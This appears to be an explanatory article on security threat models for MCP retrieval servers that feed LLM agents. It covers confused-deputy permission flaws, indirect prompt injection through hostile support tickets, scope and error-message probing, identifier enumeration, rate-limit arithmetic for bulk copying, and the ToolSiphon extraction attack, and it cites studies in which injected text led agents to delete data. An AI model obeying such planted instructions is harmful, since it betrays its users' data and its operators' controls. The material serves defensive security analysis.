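# Threat models for retrieval servers that expose data to LLM agents

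## How a retrieval server differs from one application reading one database

A retrieval server is a program that gives other programs tools to search a collection of documents or fetch documents and records from it. Many of its callers are LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and calls tools over several steps to carry out a task. If a user asks why an invoice will not export, an agent might search the software vendor's help pages, open two of them, look in the user's mailbox for the error message, and then write an answer or file a support request. Exposing data this way creates two security problems that barely exist when a company's own application is the only program reading its data. Outsiders can probe the data source and copy its contents in bulk, and text from the data source can steer the agent that reads it.

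A language model works from its training and its context, which is the text available to it during the current task. Retrieval adds outside material to that context. The operator of a retrieval server splits the collection, or corpus, into passages called chunks, often a few paragraphs long. Software then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. To run a search, the software converts the question in the same way and returns the chunks whose lists are most similar to the question's.

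Agents mostly reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though automated builds inflate such counts. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives a clearer sign of use in the same announcement, where it says that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

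### What a threat model states

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system and the assumptions behind that judgement. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, starts by breaking the system down. The analyst looks for entry points where an attacker could interact with it, assets the attacker would want, and the access rights the system grants to outsiders. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists customer trust and system availability as assets, along with data such as credit card numbers.

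A useful threat model also specifies what the attacker can do and which components are trusted. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of MCP servers in front of SQL databases, treats the server process, the software it depends on and every input that influences a tool call as untrusted. It treats as trusted the people who deploy the server, the machine's report of which process sent a query, and the database's enforcement of its own rules. The model excludes attackers who have taken over the machine's operating system, so the defence is not guaranteed to work against them.

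A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. According to the teaching notes *Overview of Threat Modeling*, calls across the boundary often need authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking what the caller may do), and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* recommends starting with security engineer Adam Shostack's question, "What are we working on?", and answering it with a diagram of how data flows.

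### The company's own application

A hypothetical software company has a support knowledge base of 50,000 chunks. The chunks come from public help articles, guides for customers on a paid plan, notes for support staff, and old support tickets, which include text that customers typed.

At first only the company's web application reads the store. A customer logs in and types "cannot export invoices" into a search box. The application checks the login, looks up the customer's plan, and runs a query its programmers wrote in advance to find the five nearest chunks that the plan may read. The query is parameterised, meaning the application sends the customer's words separately from the command so that they cannot change it. The application connects with a single credential, which can read all 50,000 chunks. The store returns five chunks, the application formats them as a web page, and a person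 reads them.

With a single application-to-data boundary, only one application, written by the data's owner, queries the data store. A programmer can still forget the filter on the customer's plan, and somebody can write a script that submits the search form all night. But the owner wrote every query that reaches the store and can test them all before release.

### The same question through an MCP server

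Now the company offers the same data through two MCP tools. The `search` tool takes a query and returns the five best chunks with their titles and identifiers. The `fetch` tool takes an identifier and returns the entire document. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* calls for these two read-only tools on any server that feeds ChatGPT's deep research feature. Microsoft (2026) runs a close real-world counterpart to this example, a public documentation server launched in June 2025 that uses the same knowledge service as Ask Learn, its own chat application.

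The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It creates an internal client, or connector, for each server it uses. The server is the program that offers tools or data. According to the architecture page of the MCP specification, the host enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the information it needs.

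The exchange begins with discovery, when the client sends a `tools/list` request. The support company's server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host then merges these tools with those of every other server the user has connected, as the Model Context Protocol documentation describes, and gives the model the combined list. Microsoft found that small changes to the wording of a tool's description could materially change how often models used the tool.

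Next the user asks the assistant why invoices will not export. The model selects `search` and writes the query itself. It may write "invoice export error" or a longer query that includes the customer's name and software version. The same question may produce a different query on another day. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. In practice, a call may run without anyone reviewing it. OpenAI's own example skips approval for `search` and `fetch` because neither can change anything.

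The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the query. Since July 2026, each request has been self-contained, with no opening handshake, and includes the protocol version and the client's name. The client chooses this name, so it helps with debugging but doesn't prove who the client is. An access token can prove that, and the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it. Some servers require no token, such as OpenAI's public server for its own documentation.

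When the request arrives, the server queries the data store under its own credential. In OpenAI's sample code, the key is stored in the server's environment, and the `search` function passes the query string unchanged to the store. The `fetch` function returns the document with the given identifier and does not itself check who is asking. OpenAI recommends adding OAuth, the usual standard for issuing access tokens, to protect the data, but even then the store receives little information about the caller. Ma and colleagues point out that a database normally authorizes a query based on the server's connection, without taking the agent or its user into account.

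Finally, the server returns the chunks, and the host adds them to the conversation. The support company's text is then in the same context as the user's question, the results of earlier calls, and the tools of every other connected server. The model can call `fetch` for more detail, but it can also call a tool that sends mail.

The table marks each trust boundary along the way.

| What crosses | Company's own web application | MCP server with `search` and `fetch` |
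|---|---|---|
| Text enters the knowledge base | Staff and customers write it | Staff and customers write it |
| A question reaches the company | From a browser, through the company's own form | From a client that the company did not write |
| A query reaches the store | A fixed query under the application's credential | A query with model-written text, under the server's credential |
| The result leaves the company | As a page for a person to read | As text for a model that the company did not choose |
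| The result meets other tools and data | No such crossing | Inside the host, in the model's context |

Only the crossing in the last row is new. The middle three already existed, but the company no longer controls the party on the other side. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) divides the system in a similar way. It advises placing agents, plugins, models and end users in separate trust zones and treating the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step.

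### Assumptions that no longer hold

The web application had a known caller, but a remote MCP server typically serves many clients, and Microsoft presents it as an advantage that any compatible agent can connect. When Microsoft's engineers renamed a parameter from `question` to `query`, between 2% and 5% of requests broke because some clients had copied the old tool definition into their code instead of fetching the current one, as the protocol intends. Microsoft had to accept both names for a while. Hostile callers can also behave in ways the operator did not expect, and they don't need a language model, since a short script can send a `tools/call` request. An operator also can't assume that anyone has checked the caller's identity, because the NSA reported in May 2026 that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely.

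The application's queries were also predictable. The company's programmers could list every form of query it would send, with only the customer's words varying. The input schema for `search` requires only a string, which places almost no limit on what a client can send. Query volume also differs. At five chunks a search, 10,000 searches with no overlap would cover the whole knowledge base, and a script sending one a second would finish in under three hours. Real searches overlap, so the script would need more of them, though `fetch` reduces the work by returning whole documents. The same script could attack the old search form, but it would stand out there among people typing. It is harder to spot at an MCP server, where ordinary traffic also comes from programs that send several searches in a row.

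Identity is the subtlest of these changes, because the web application also used one credential for all its customers. That was tolerable because the program holding the credential also knew the customer's plan and wrote the query. With MCP, a person's permissions must pass through a host, a client, an access token and a server before a request reaches the store. If the server drops them, the store will not detect the omission, because the server's credential is valid for everything.

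Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a nearly true story from the computing service Tymshare. A compiler there let users name a file for optional debugging output. The lecture notes *Confused Deputy* give the rest of the story. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The permission check worked correctly, but the compiler held one authority from its user and another from the administrator, and nothing tied each request to the right one.

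The support company's server can be misused in the same way as the compiler. A customer on the free plan passes `fetch` the identifier of a note meant only for support staff. The server's credential can read the note, so the store returns it. Only a check inside the server against that customer's permissions would prevent this.

Ma and colleagues examined 254 public repositories of MCP servers for SQL databases. In 207 of them (81.5%), the setup instructions specified broader database authority than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven specified root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contained only operations that read or insert rows. The researchers also built a demonstration in which hostile text in the agent's context led a nominally read-only analytics server to delete a table of names and email addresses, because the server's credential allowed it. The survey compared documentation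 with source code, so it shows what developers recommend but not what companies deploy. Ma and colleagues propose capping each server process at reading, writing or administration. This would have prevented the deletion, but it would do little for a retrieval server, which only needs to read and has to control who may read which data.

The last assumption was that output is inert. A customer who finds a sentence in an old ticket telling the reader to forward some emails will ignore it. The main danger of hostile text on a web page is that a browser will run it as code, and web developers have established defences against that. A language model has no comparable separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a parameterised query works because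 a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model receives its instructions and data in the same stream, and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far.

An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. David C considers the model itself a confused deputy, and an "inherently confusable" one, because no known fix removes the underlying weakness. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to favour their user's instructions or by marking retrieved text as data. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing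 will ever rule out prompt injection the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection.

OpenAI's guide applies the point to a case very close to the running example. An attacker sends a customer support request containing a prompt injection, and the request becomes part of the data that an MCP server can return. OpenAI warns that trusting the server's developer does not make this safe, because the user would have to trust all the content that the server can reach. That content cannot all be trusted if the knowledge base includes customers' tickets.

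Some of this risk exists without MCP. Many companies already put a model inside their own application to summarise search results, as Microsoft does with Ask Learn, and that model can also read a hostile ticket. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested the same injection attacks against agents with and without MCP. Hostile content in retrieved resources succeeded in 31.2% of attempts when the tools were direct function calls and in 47.8% when they went through MCP. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all long superseded, so neither rate should be applied to current systems. The larger difference is in what the model can do after reading hostile content. A company that runs its own support chatbot chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which tools it gets. If search is the only tool, a hostile ticket can do little more than produce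 a bad answer. A company that runs an MCP server doesn't know whether the agent connecting to it also has access to a mailbox, a payment account or a customer database.

### The two threats

The external-client threat is that a caller outside the operator's control does harm by sending requests to a retrieval server or to an agent in front of it. The threat arises because callers are unknown and their queries are unpredictable, and the server's broad credential makes it worse. The assets at risk, which belong mainly to the support company, are the restricted chunks, the value of the collection as a whole, and the availability of the service. The attacker needs the patience to send many requests and, unless the server is open, an account.

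The returned-content threat is harm done by text that a retrieval server returns and a model then reads. The attacker may never contact the server. They only need to get a passage into the knowledge base, for instance by filing a ticket, and wait for a search to return it. Much of what the attacker wants belongs to the agent's user, such as private mail, files, or data from another server, though a false answer from the knowledge base can also do harm. The defence is split awkwardly between the support company, which controls what enters the knowledge base, and the maker of the host, which controls what the model may do after reading it. The two may have no connection beyond the protocol.

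The threats can also combine. A hostile ticket may lead a legitimate user's agent to search for restricted chunks and send them elsewhere. The agent's request carries that user's valid token, so the server has no obvious reason to refuse it.

### What the server still provides

A retrieval server is still a reasonable alternative to giving each agent a database password. Ma and colleagues criticize the design but credit it with useful isolation. The credential normally stays in the server's configuration, the client reaches the data only through named tools, and the input schemas limit the form of the client's requests. Microsoft's server, for example, lets outside agents only search and fetch. They cannot set the number of results, the choice of index, relevance thresholds or filters, although the knowledge service behind the server accepts all of these settings.

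The server is also a single place to apply checks. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It allows a server to list different tools for callers with different scopes, which are named permissions attached to an access token, so the support company could hide a staff search tool from customers. Since July 2026, requests have also carried the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway in front of the server can count calls to `search` without reading the message body. A check in any of these places covers every agent that uses the server, whoever wrote it. But the protocol cannot ensure that the company carries out the checks, and the NSA complains that MCP's security depends heavily on the discipline of whoever implements it.

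### Honest servers and malicious ones

The support company is honest. It runs the code it says it runs, and the threats come from its callers or from text that other people wrote. Much of the writing on MCP security instead treats the server's operator as the attacker. OpenAI's guide describes a flight-booking server that asks for the user's income, home address and a summary of the conversation before it will look up a timetable. Maloyan and Namiot mostly study an attacker who controls one of several servers connected to the same host. In their tests, the attack success rate rose from 47.8% with that server alone to 78.3% with five servers connected. Their most successful attack, at 67.2%, used a feature called sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to complete a prompt. The July 2026 release deprecated sampling, although it will keep working for at least a year.

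Users can reduce the danger from malicious servers by connecting only to those run by known companies, as OpenAI advises. But even if the support company's server were considered reputable, it could still return a hostile ticket, and the company would face the same threat from hostile callers.

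## What a server tells a caller who tests its permissions and limits

When the support company's web application sends a bad query, the database returns the error message to the company's own code, and customers see only what the programmers chose to display. An MCP server sends its error messages to callers its operator does not know. Agents rely on the server's replies to learn which tools exist, which permissions they lack and how fast they may send requests, but a hostile caller can collect the same replies to plan an attack.

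The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 governs most of these replies. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the disclosures below are only recommended, so an operator has some freedom to disclose less.

### Four revisions of the authorization rules

MCP launched with no authorization rules, so developers had to invent their own or go without. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the later changes. A March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth. In June 2025, the protocol made MCP servers formally responsible for checking tokens and required each client to name the server it wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token meant for another service. The November 2025 revision let a client identify itself by the web address of a document describing it. In July 2026, the protocol deprecated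 an older method, automatic client registration, and tightened the checks on which authorization server (the program that asks the user for consent and issues tokens) had answered a client. Authorization itself is still optional, according to the official authorization page of the Model Context Protocol specification, so a server can comply without having any.

### Before the caller has a token

Attackers are already looking for MCP servers. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) found correctly formed MCP opening handshakes from 49 internet addresses in 14 days of logs from one small web host. The host ran no MCP server, so nothing answered. Santander Pelaez expects that a scanner that got an answer would list the server's tools next.

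The July 2026 revision replaced that handshake with a request called `server/discover`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every server must support this request, which returns the server's protocol versions, capabilities and identity. An open server returns these to anyone. A server that requires tokens rejects a request without one, but under the login sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), its response includes HTTP status 401 and the address of a metadata document. That document gives the location of the authorization server and can include a list of permissions called `scopes_supported`. Clients need to read it before anyone has logged in, so outsiders can read it too.

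Suppose the support company defines four scopes: `help:read` for public articles, `guides:read` for the paid guides, `tickets:read` for old tickets and `staff:read` for internal notes. If it publishes all four, anyone can learn that the server also holds tickets and staff notes. That is a small leak by itself, but it shows a thief which tokens are worth stealing.

The published list matters more for its effect on what honest clients request. The server should put the scopes a request needs into its 401 reply, and the client should then ask for those. If the reply contains no scopes, the Model Context Protocol specification directs the client to request every scope on the published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a particular server to choose. So a company that publishes every scope and leaves them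 out of its 401 replies will end up with customers' agents requesting all four permissions to read a help article. Anyone who finds one of the resulting tokens in a log file gets every permission the user was eligible for.

The guide's remedy is scope minimization, in which the server publishes only a low-risk baseline of scopes and clients request more when they first need them. The guide also warns against wildcard scopes such as `files:*` and against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. Users also decline consent dialogs that list too many permissions. The support company would publish only `help:read` and name that scope in every 401 reply.

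### A refusal that names the missing permission

A short public list only delays disclosing the other scopes, because a client still has to learn about them. When a customer's agent holds a token for `help:read` and tries to fetch a paid guide, the server should return HTTP status 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope. The client combines that scope with those it already has, sends the user back to the authorization server for consent, and tries again with the new token. This is step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol specification. Under the specification, servers should name all the missing scopes at once, because revealing them one by one would make the user consent several times.

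A caller can learn which scopes a document requires by sending requests it expects to fail and recording the scopes the server returns. The specification lets a server determine the required scopes from the arguments of each request, so a `fetch` for document 4,101 might return `guides:read`, while a `fetch` for document 4,102 might return `staff:read`. A script that repeated this for every document could sort the company's whole collection by sensitivity without opening any restricted documents.

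A customer who learns the name of the `staff:read` scope still has to get it from the authorization server, which should refuse. But MCP leaves the implementation of that server to whoever builds it. If the server grants whatever the user approves, the customer can request the scope named in the 403 reply, approve it, and get it.

A vaguer refusal would hurt honest customers. Someone who upgraded this morning still has yesterday's token, and their agent can fix that only if it learns that `guides:read` is missing. The Model Context Protocol guide lets operators name only the scopes for the failed request, add related ones that are commonly used together, or add others the client may soon need. Longer lists mean fewer interruptions for the user, but they reveal more and put more permissions into each token. A read-only retrieval server has few scopes, so the shortest list would add only a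 few prompts for its users.

Under the specification, clients should retry a few times at most and then treat the refusal as permanent. A hostile client will ignore this, which makes it easier to spot. The guide recommends logging each request for more scopes along with what the authorization server granted. Refusals are also worth counting, since 300 in an hour on a free customer's token is almost certainly not normal use.

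Even when a token has the correct scope, the server needs to make further checks. The guide lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. A token with `tickets:read` shows that the caller may read tickets, but the server still has to determine whose tickets the caller may read.

### What the tool list gives away

The reply to `tools/list` gives each tool's name, description and input schema, and can include an output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes an example `list_users` tool whose output schema specifies an identifier, a name and an email address for each user. A caller would know from the list alone that one request to this tool returns everyone's contact details.

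Some tools make a slow attack unnecessary. *vstash* (Steffens, 2026) describes a document search program whose MCP server offers 16 tools, including `search`, `list` and `export`. This is harmless in vstash because the program runs on the user's own machine and holds the user's own documents. If the support company copied the interface for a public server, an attacker reading the tool list would immediately find `export`.

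Operators can't just remove the tool descriptions, because models read them to choose tools. They can hide a tool such as `search_staff_notes` from callers without the right scope, but the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't let the tool list vary by connection or in response to earlier requests on that connection. So the support company isn't allowed to shorten the list for a connection that has been probing. It would have to revoke the caller's token or reduce its scopes instead.

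Filtering complicates caching. Since July 2026, list replies must include a field that controls whether shared intermediaries, such as a company's proxy, may store them. A filtered list needs the value `private`. If the company leaves the field at `public`, a proxy could store a list it fetched for a staff member and serve it to a customer.

A caller can also guess the name of a hidden tool. If the server returns "unknown tool" for invented names but 403 for `search_staff_notes`, the caller learns that the tool exists. Returning "unknown tool" in both cases prevents this, but it also defeats step-up authorization. A staff member's agent that starts with only `help:read` will never see the staff tool, so it won't make the call that would prompt for `staff:read`. Scope minimization and filtered lists are each reasonable alone, but together they can lock out the people the hidden tool was for.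 The company could avoid this by running a separate server for staff, but it would then have to maintain two.

### "Not found" and "forbidden"

MCP servers can also offer data as resources, which a client reads by address without calling a tool. If a client requests a resource that doesn't exist, Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) requires the server to return an error rather than an empty result, so that the client can tell a missing resource from an empty one. The page has no matching rule for a resource that exists but that the caller isn't allowed to read. A developer who follows the authorization page will return 403 in that case, which differs from the reply for a missing resource.

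If a server replies differently for forbidden and missing notes, a caller can test guesses. If `staff/price-rise-2027` produces "forbidden" and `staff/price-rise-2028` produces "not found", the caller has learned most of the secret without reading the note. The server can prevent this by returning "not found" for both, which the specification permits because it only recommends the 403 reply. But the server would then also tell a customer with an old token that a guide they have paid for doesn't exist.

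The company can decide what a refusal should reveal by asking whether the document's existence is a secret. It advertises its paid guides, so a refusal that names `guides:read` helps the customer without revealing anything secret. If a caller requests staff notes or another customer's tickets, the server should respond as it would for a document that doesn't exist.

The July revision also changed the error code for a missing resource from -32002 to -32602. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the change, only 5 of 10 software kits used the old code, and the change had no security implications. The security assessment seems right. The new code also covers unknown tools and malformed requests, so the code alone is slightly less informative than before, but the message in the specification's example still reads "Resource not found".

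The Model Context Protocol specification encourages tools, such as the support company's `fetch`, to return detailed errors with "actionable feedback" that a model can use to correct its request. It also recommends that clients pass these errors to the model. In its example, a travel tool rejects a departure date, explains that the date must be in the future and supplies today's date. A search tool could similarly respond to an unknown collection name by listing the valid ones. This would let an honest agent recover in one step, but it would also give a hostile caller a list of every collection. The server can prevent this by listing only the collections that the caller may search, since an honest agent has no use for the others.

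### Why a server may not pass tokens along

A developer at the support company might try to fix the confused deputy problem by forwarding each user's token to the store, so that the store can identify the user. If the server does not check that it was the token's intended recipient, this is known in the Model Context Protocol as token passthrough. The protocol's specification forbids a server to forward any token that was not issued for it.

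The Model Context Protocol guide describes the risks of letting the same token work at both the MCP server and the store. A client can take the token directly to the store and bypass the server's rate limits and input checks. The store's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to reconstruct. Someone who steals a token from an unrelated service could also use the MCP server to reach the data. When several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into the least secure one can get into the others.

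The ban removes these routes but not the original problem, because the server must still query the store under its own credential and apply each user's permissions itself. However, it keeps every request passing through the one program where the company can check and count it.

### A required limit with no number

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but it doesn't specify a number, a time period, or whose calls to count together. A server could comply by allowing one call a minute per person or a million an hour in total.

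Splunk sells software for searching machine logs. Its *MCP Server rate limiting* explains how an administrator can cap the number of tool calls per minute to Splunk's MCP server, both in total and for each tool. Neither cap is on by default. With the total cap on, one busy caller can use up the allowance and block everyone else until the next minute begins, and an attacker could do this deliberately to interrupt the service.

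Separate allowances avoid that, but the operator must then decide what to count by:

- **The client's name** is useless for this purpose, since clients choose their own, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns servers not to rely on it for security decisions.
- **The registered client identity** in OAuth is somewhat better, but all the users of a popular assistant may share one. An attacker can also borrow it. The Model Context Protocol guide describes how a program on a user's own machine can present a well-known client's identity and receive a token under that name.
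- **The internet address** groups people badly, since thousands of users of a hosted assistant may arrive from the same few addresses. An attacker, meanwhile, can spread requests over many, as the scanners in Santander Pelaez's logs may have done.
- **The token** looks precise, but tokens expire and clients replace them. If each new token starts a new count, a caller only needs to log in again.
- **The user account**, read from a token that the server has verified, survives a change of client, address or token. Its weakness is that one person can open several accounts.

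For the support company, the account is the best choice, perhaps with a generous cap on the whole server as well. A server that requires no login can base its limits only on addresses and totals. That is acceptable for public documentation, whose owner has little to lose if somebody copies it.

Statelessness makes it harder to count a caller's requests. Until July 2026, a client could hold a session with a server, identified by a header on each request. The new revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request without sharing storage with the others, according to the release announcement. But a rate limit still requires a record of earlier requests. If the support company runs four copies and each keeps its own count, a cap of 60 calls a minute becomes 240 for a caller whose requests are spread evenly among them. Splunk's own limits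 work this way, according to its documentation. The company needs either a counter that all the copies share or a gateway that all requests pass through.

A gateway that counts calls by the tool name in the HTTP header relies on that header being accurate. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, warns that an attacker can put one value in the header and another in the message body. The gateway might then count a call to a lightweight tool while the server runs a resource-intensive one. The specification defines an error for mismatched headers, which protects the count if the server compares the header with the body.

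When a caller reaches the limit, the operator has to decide how much the server should reveal. MCP defines three error codes, and none is for rate limits. Servers that use HTTP can return its standard status 429, "too many requests", with a header giving the number of seconds to wait. An attacker can use that number to run a script just below the limit, but hiding it hurts the operator more than the attacker. The attacker can still find the limit in a few minutes by sending requests until they fail and timing how long the failures last, and honest agents that don't know how long to wait may retry at once and add to the load.

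### How long 50,000 chunks take to copy

If the support company raises its search results from five chunks per call to ten and allows 60 calls a minute, an attacker needs at least 5,000 calls, or about 83 minutes, to see all 50,000 chunks. This minimum assumes that no chunk appears twice.

A more realistic estimate assumes that each call returns ten random chunks. One call misses a particular chunk with probability 1 − k/N, so q calls all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q, which is very close to e^(−qk/N). After q calls, the attacker has therefore seen about 1 − e^(−qk/N) of the collection. This share is 63% after 5,000 calls. To reach 90%, the attacker needs 5,000 × ln 10, or about 11,500 calls.

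| Share of chunks seen | Calls | At 60 a minute | At 500 a day | At 500 a day from each of 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,466 | 58 minutes | 6.9 days | 17 hours |
| 90% | 11,513 | 3.2 hours | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 99% | 23,026 | 6.4 hours | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 100% with no repeats | 5,000 | 83 minutes | 10 days | 1 day |

The per-minute cap, the only kind in Splunk's design, protects the server from overload but barely slows the copying. An attacker willing to wait an afternoon can finish without exceeding it. The daily cap stretches the same work from hours to weeks. Without any cap, the search software would not slow the attacker much either. Steffens measured an average search time of 22.1 milliseconds on a test collection of 50,000 chunks, so 11,500 consecutive searches would take just over four minutes, excluding network delays.

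Splitting the requests across several accounts divides the time by the number of accounts. Ten accounts cut 23 days to 2.3, and fifty cut it to 11 hours. A daily cap is therefore only as effective as the barrier to opening more accounts. Requiring a paid plan or a verified company email address makes extra accounts harder to get, while a free sign-up form does almost nothing to prevent them.

The company could lower the cap, but its customers would soon notice. To make one account take a year to reach 90%, it would have to allow only 32 calls a day, enough for an agent that runs five searches per question to handle six questions. Ten accounts would still reach 90% in about five weeks. No cap can block a patient thief without also blocking a heavy user who sends the same number of calls, so the cap mostly gives somebody time to notice the pattern.

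Counting calls can also understate how much text leaves the server. By default, vstash adds the neighbouring chunks to each search result, and Steffens found that this returned 2.64 times as much text. If the support company did the same, the attacker might need about 4,400 calls instead of 11,500, which would take about 73 minutes at 60 calls a minute. A daily cap on the chunks or words each account receives would still work however long the results were.

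The random model is only a rough guide, because search results are far from random. Chunks on popular subjects come back repeatedly and some obscure ones hardly ever reach the top ten, which slows the attacker down. But an attacker can recover chunks faster by reading the results and writing new queries aimed at whatever is still missing. Researchers have measured how much such attacks recover in practice, and those measurements are the better guide to the net effect.

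Permissions limit what an attacker can extract more than any cap does. If a free account can read only 10,000 of the 50,000 chunks, an attacker using it can retrieve 90% of those 10,000 in 2,300 calls, or 38 minutes, but can't retrieve the other 40,000, however many calls they make.

### Fetching by number

An attacker may not need to search. In vstash, each search result includes the chunk's row number in the database, and a tool called `get_chunk` returns any chunk by that number. Databases usually assign row numbers in order, so if the support company's server worked the same way, a script could request chunks 1 through 50,000 in turn. At one chunk per call and 60 calls a minute, this would take 13.9 hours. That is slower than searching, but it reaches every chunk the server will release, including those that no query would bring to the top.

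Larger replies remove the disadvantage. If the documents that `fetch` returns average ten chunks each, an attacker who can count upwards through their IDs gets the whole collection in 5,000 calls. At 60 calls per minute, that takes 83 minutes, a minimum that searching could not reach. Batches would be faster still. vstash accepts requests for many chunks at once and splits them into groups of 900 for the database. If a remote server accepted 900 row numbers in a single call, it would release the whole collection in 56 calls, which the same limit would allow within the first minute.

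Random identifiers stop this kind of counting. A UUIDv4, a standard random identifier, has more than 5 × 10^36 possible values, so the chance that a guess matches one of 50,000 chunks is about 1 in 10^32. Unlike most measures in this section, using them withholds nothing useful from legitimate callers, who copy identifiers from search results and never need to guess one.

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the client an identifier called a handle to send back later. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses a predictable handle could take over another user's work. The MCP guide recommends random handles that the server ties to the user's verified identity. The specification's tools page adds that, on a server with logins, a handle is "a name, not a capability", so holding one should not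 be enough to use it.

A random document identifier doesn't replace the permission check on each `fetch`, because it protects a document only while it stays secret. Identifiers can leak through a shared conversation or a log file. An attacker with a paid account can also collect the identifiers of paid guides and try them from a free account after the subscription ends.

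## Rebuilding a knowledge base by asking an agent ordinary questions

A company can keep outsiders from reaching its retrieval server directly by putting its own agent in front of it. If the support company does this, customers type questions into a chat window, the agent calls `search`, and they see only the answer it writes. Outsiders can't send a raw query, read a chunk or try identifiers one by one. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a collection an attacker could still rebuild from the answers. With 200 questions, the paper's attack, ToolSiphon, recovered an average of 74.3% of the records behind a chosen tool, although the collections were small.

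The attacker has the same access as an ordinary customer and stays within their own permissions. They know roughly what the target tool is for, perhaps from the product's website, but they can't see which tools the agent calls, what it sends them or what they return. The agent answers each question as it normally would, and the harm comes from collecting enough answers to copy the knowledge base.

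### Two obstacles the agent adds

The agent accidentally hinders the attacker because it chooses how to search, and it may not use the tool the attacker wants. If the support agent has one tool for help articles and another for old tickets, a question about failed invoice exports suits both. An attacker who wants the tickets may get an answer drawn from the help articles, or a mix of the two that is hard to separate.

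The agent also shortens the question before searching. A customer might describe a problem in sixty words, and it might search for "invoice export error". An attacker who writes ten varied questions may therefore trigger the same search ten times and get the same chunks back.

ToolSiphon words its questions around what distinguishes the target tool from its competitors, so that the agent chooses the target. It splits the tool's public description into short phrases and scores each phrase c as m(c) = α(c) − β(c), where α(c) is the phrase's similarity to the target's whole description and β(c) is its similarity to the closest phrase describing a competing tool. In the support company's case, "invoice problems" would score low because both tools cover them, while "how earlier cases ended" would score high. The five highest-scoring phrases then guide the wording of the questions. An attacker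 who doesn't know the agent's other tools has a language model invent five plausible competitors for the comparison. At least 97% of the questions reached the target tool, whether the competitors were real or invented.

ToolSiphon copies specific items, such as names, identifiers and values, from earlier answers into new questions, because an agent that shortens a question is likely to keep a product name or an error code even if it drops everything around it. Each answer supplies more such items, and the program moves on when an area stops producing new ones. When Zang and colleagues tried elaborating on these items instead of copying them exactly, average coverage fell from 60% to 20%.

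### What 200 questions recovered

The experiments used six collections of 200 records each: medical consultations, financial sentences, marketing emails, Pokémon entries, Chinese statutes, and documents from a study of gender bias in search. Two collections used search by meaning, two approximate matching in a database, and two keyword ranking. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools: the target, two that resembled it, and seven unrelated ones. The attacker could ask 200 questions, as many as there were records in a collection.

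Coverage is the share of source records that the attacker recovered. The researchers' software paired each reconstructed record with at most one source record, and the pair counted as a recovery if GPT-5.4 judged them to be the same record with its core information intact. Textual recovery measures how much of the original wording survived, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Semantic similarity measures whether the meaning survived.

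A fourth measure penalises padding. It adds up the quality scores of the matched pairs to get C, then computes 2C/(N + M), where N is the number of source records and M is the number the attacker produced. An attacker who copied 100 of 200 records perfectly and produced nothing else would score 67%. Adding 100 irrelevant records would lower that to about 50%.

When the attacker had descriptions of the agent's other tools, ToolSiphon achieved 74.3% coverage, 83.2% textual recovery and 90.2% semantic similarity. Without those descriptions, coverage was 66.3%. The best earlier attack, a version of IKEA adapted to this setting, reached 47.0% coverage with the descriptions and 42.2% without them. IKEA asks natural-looking questions about keywords from the subject and favours keywords that have already produced useful answers. It found little more after 50 to 70 questions, while ToolSiphon was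 still finding new records at 200.

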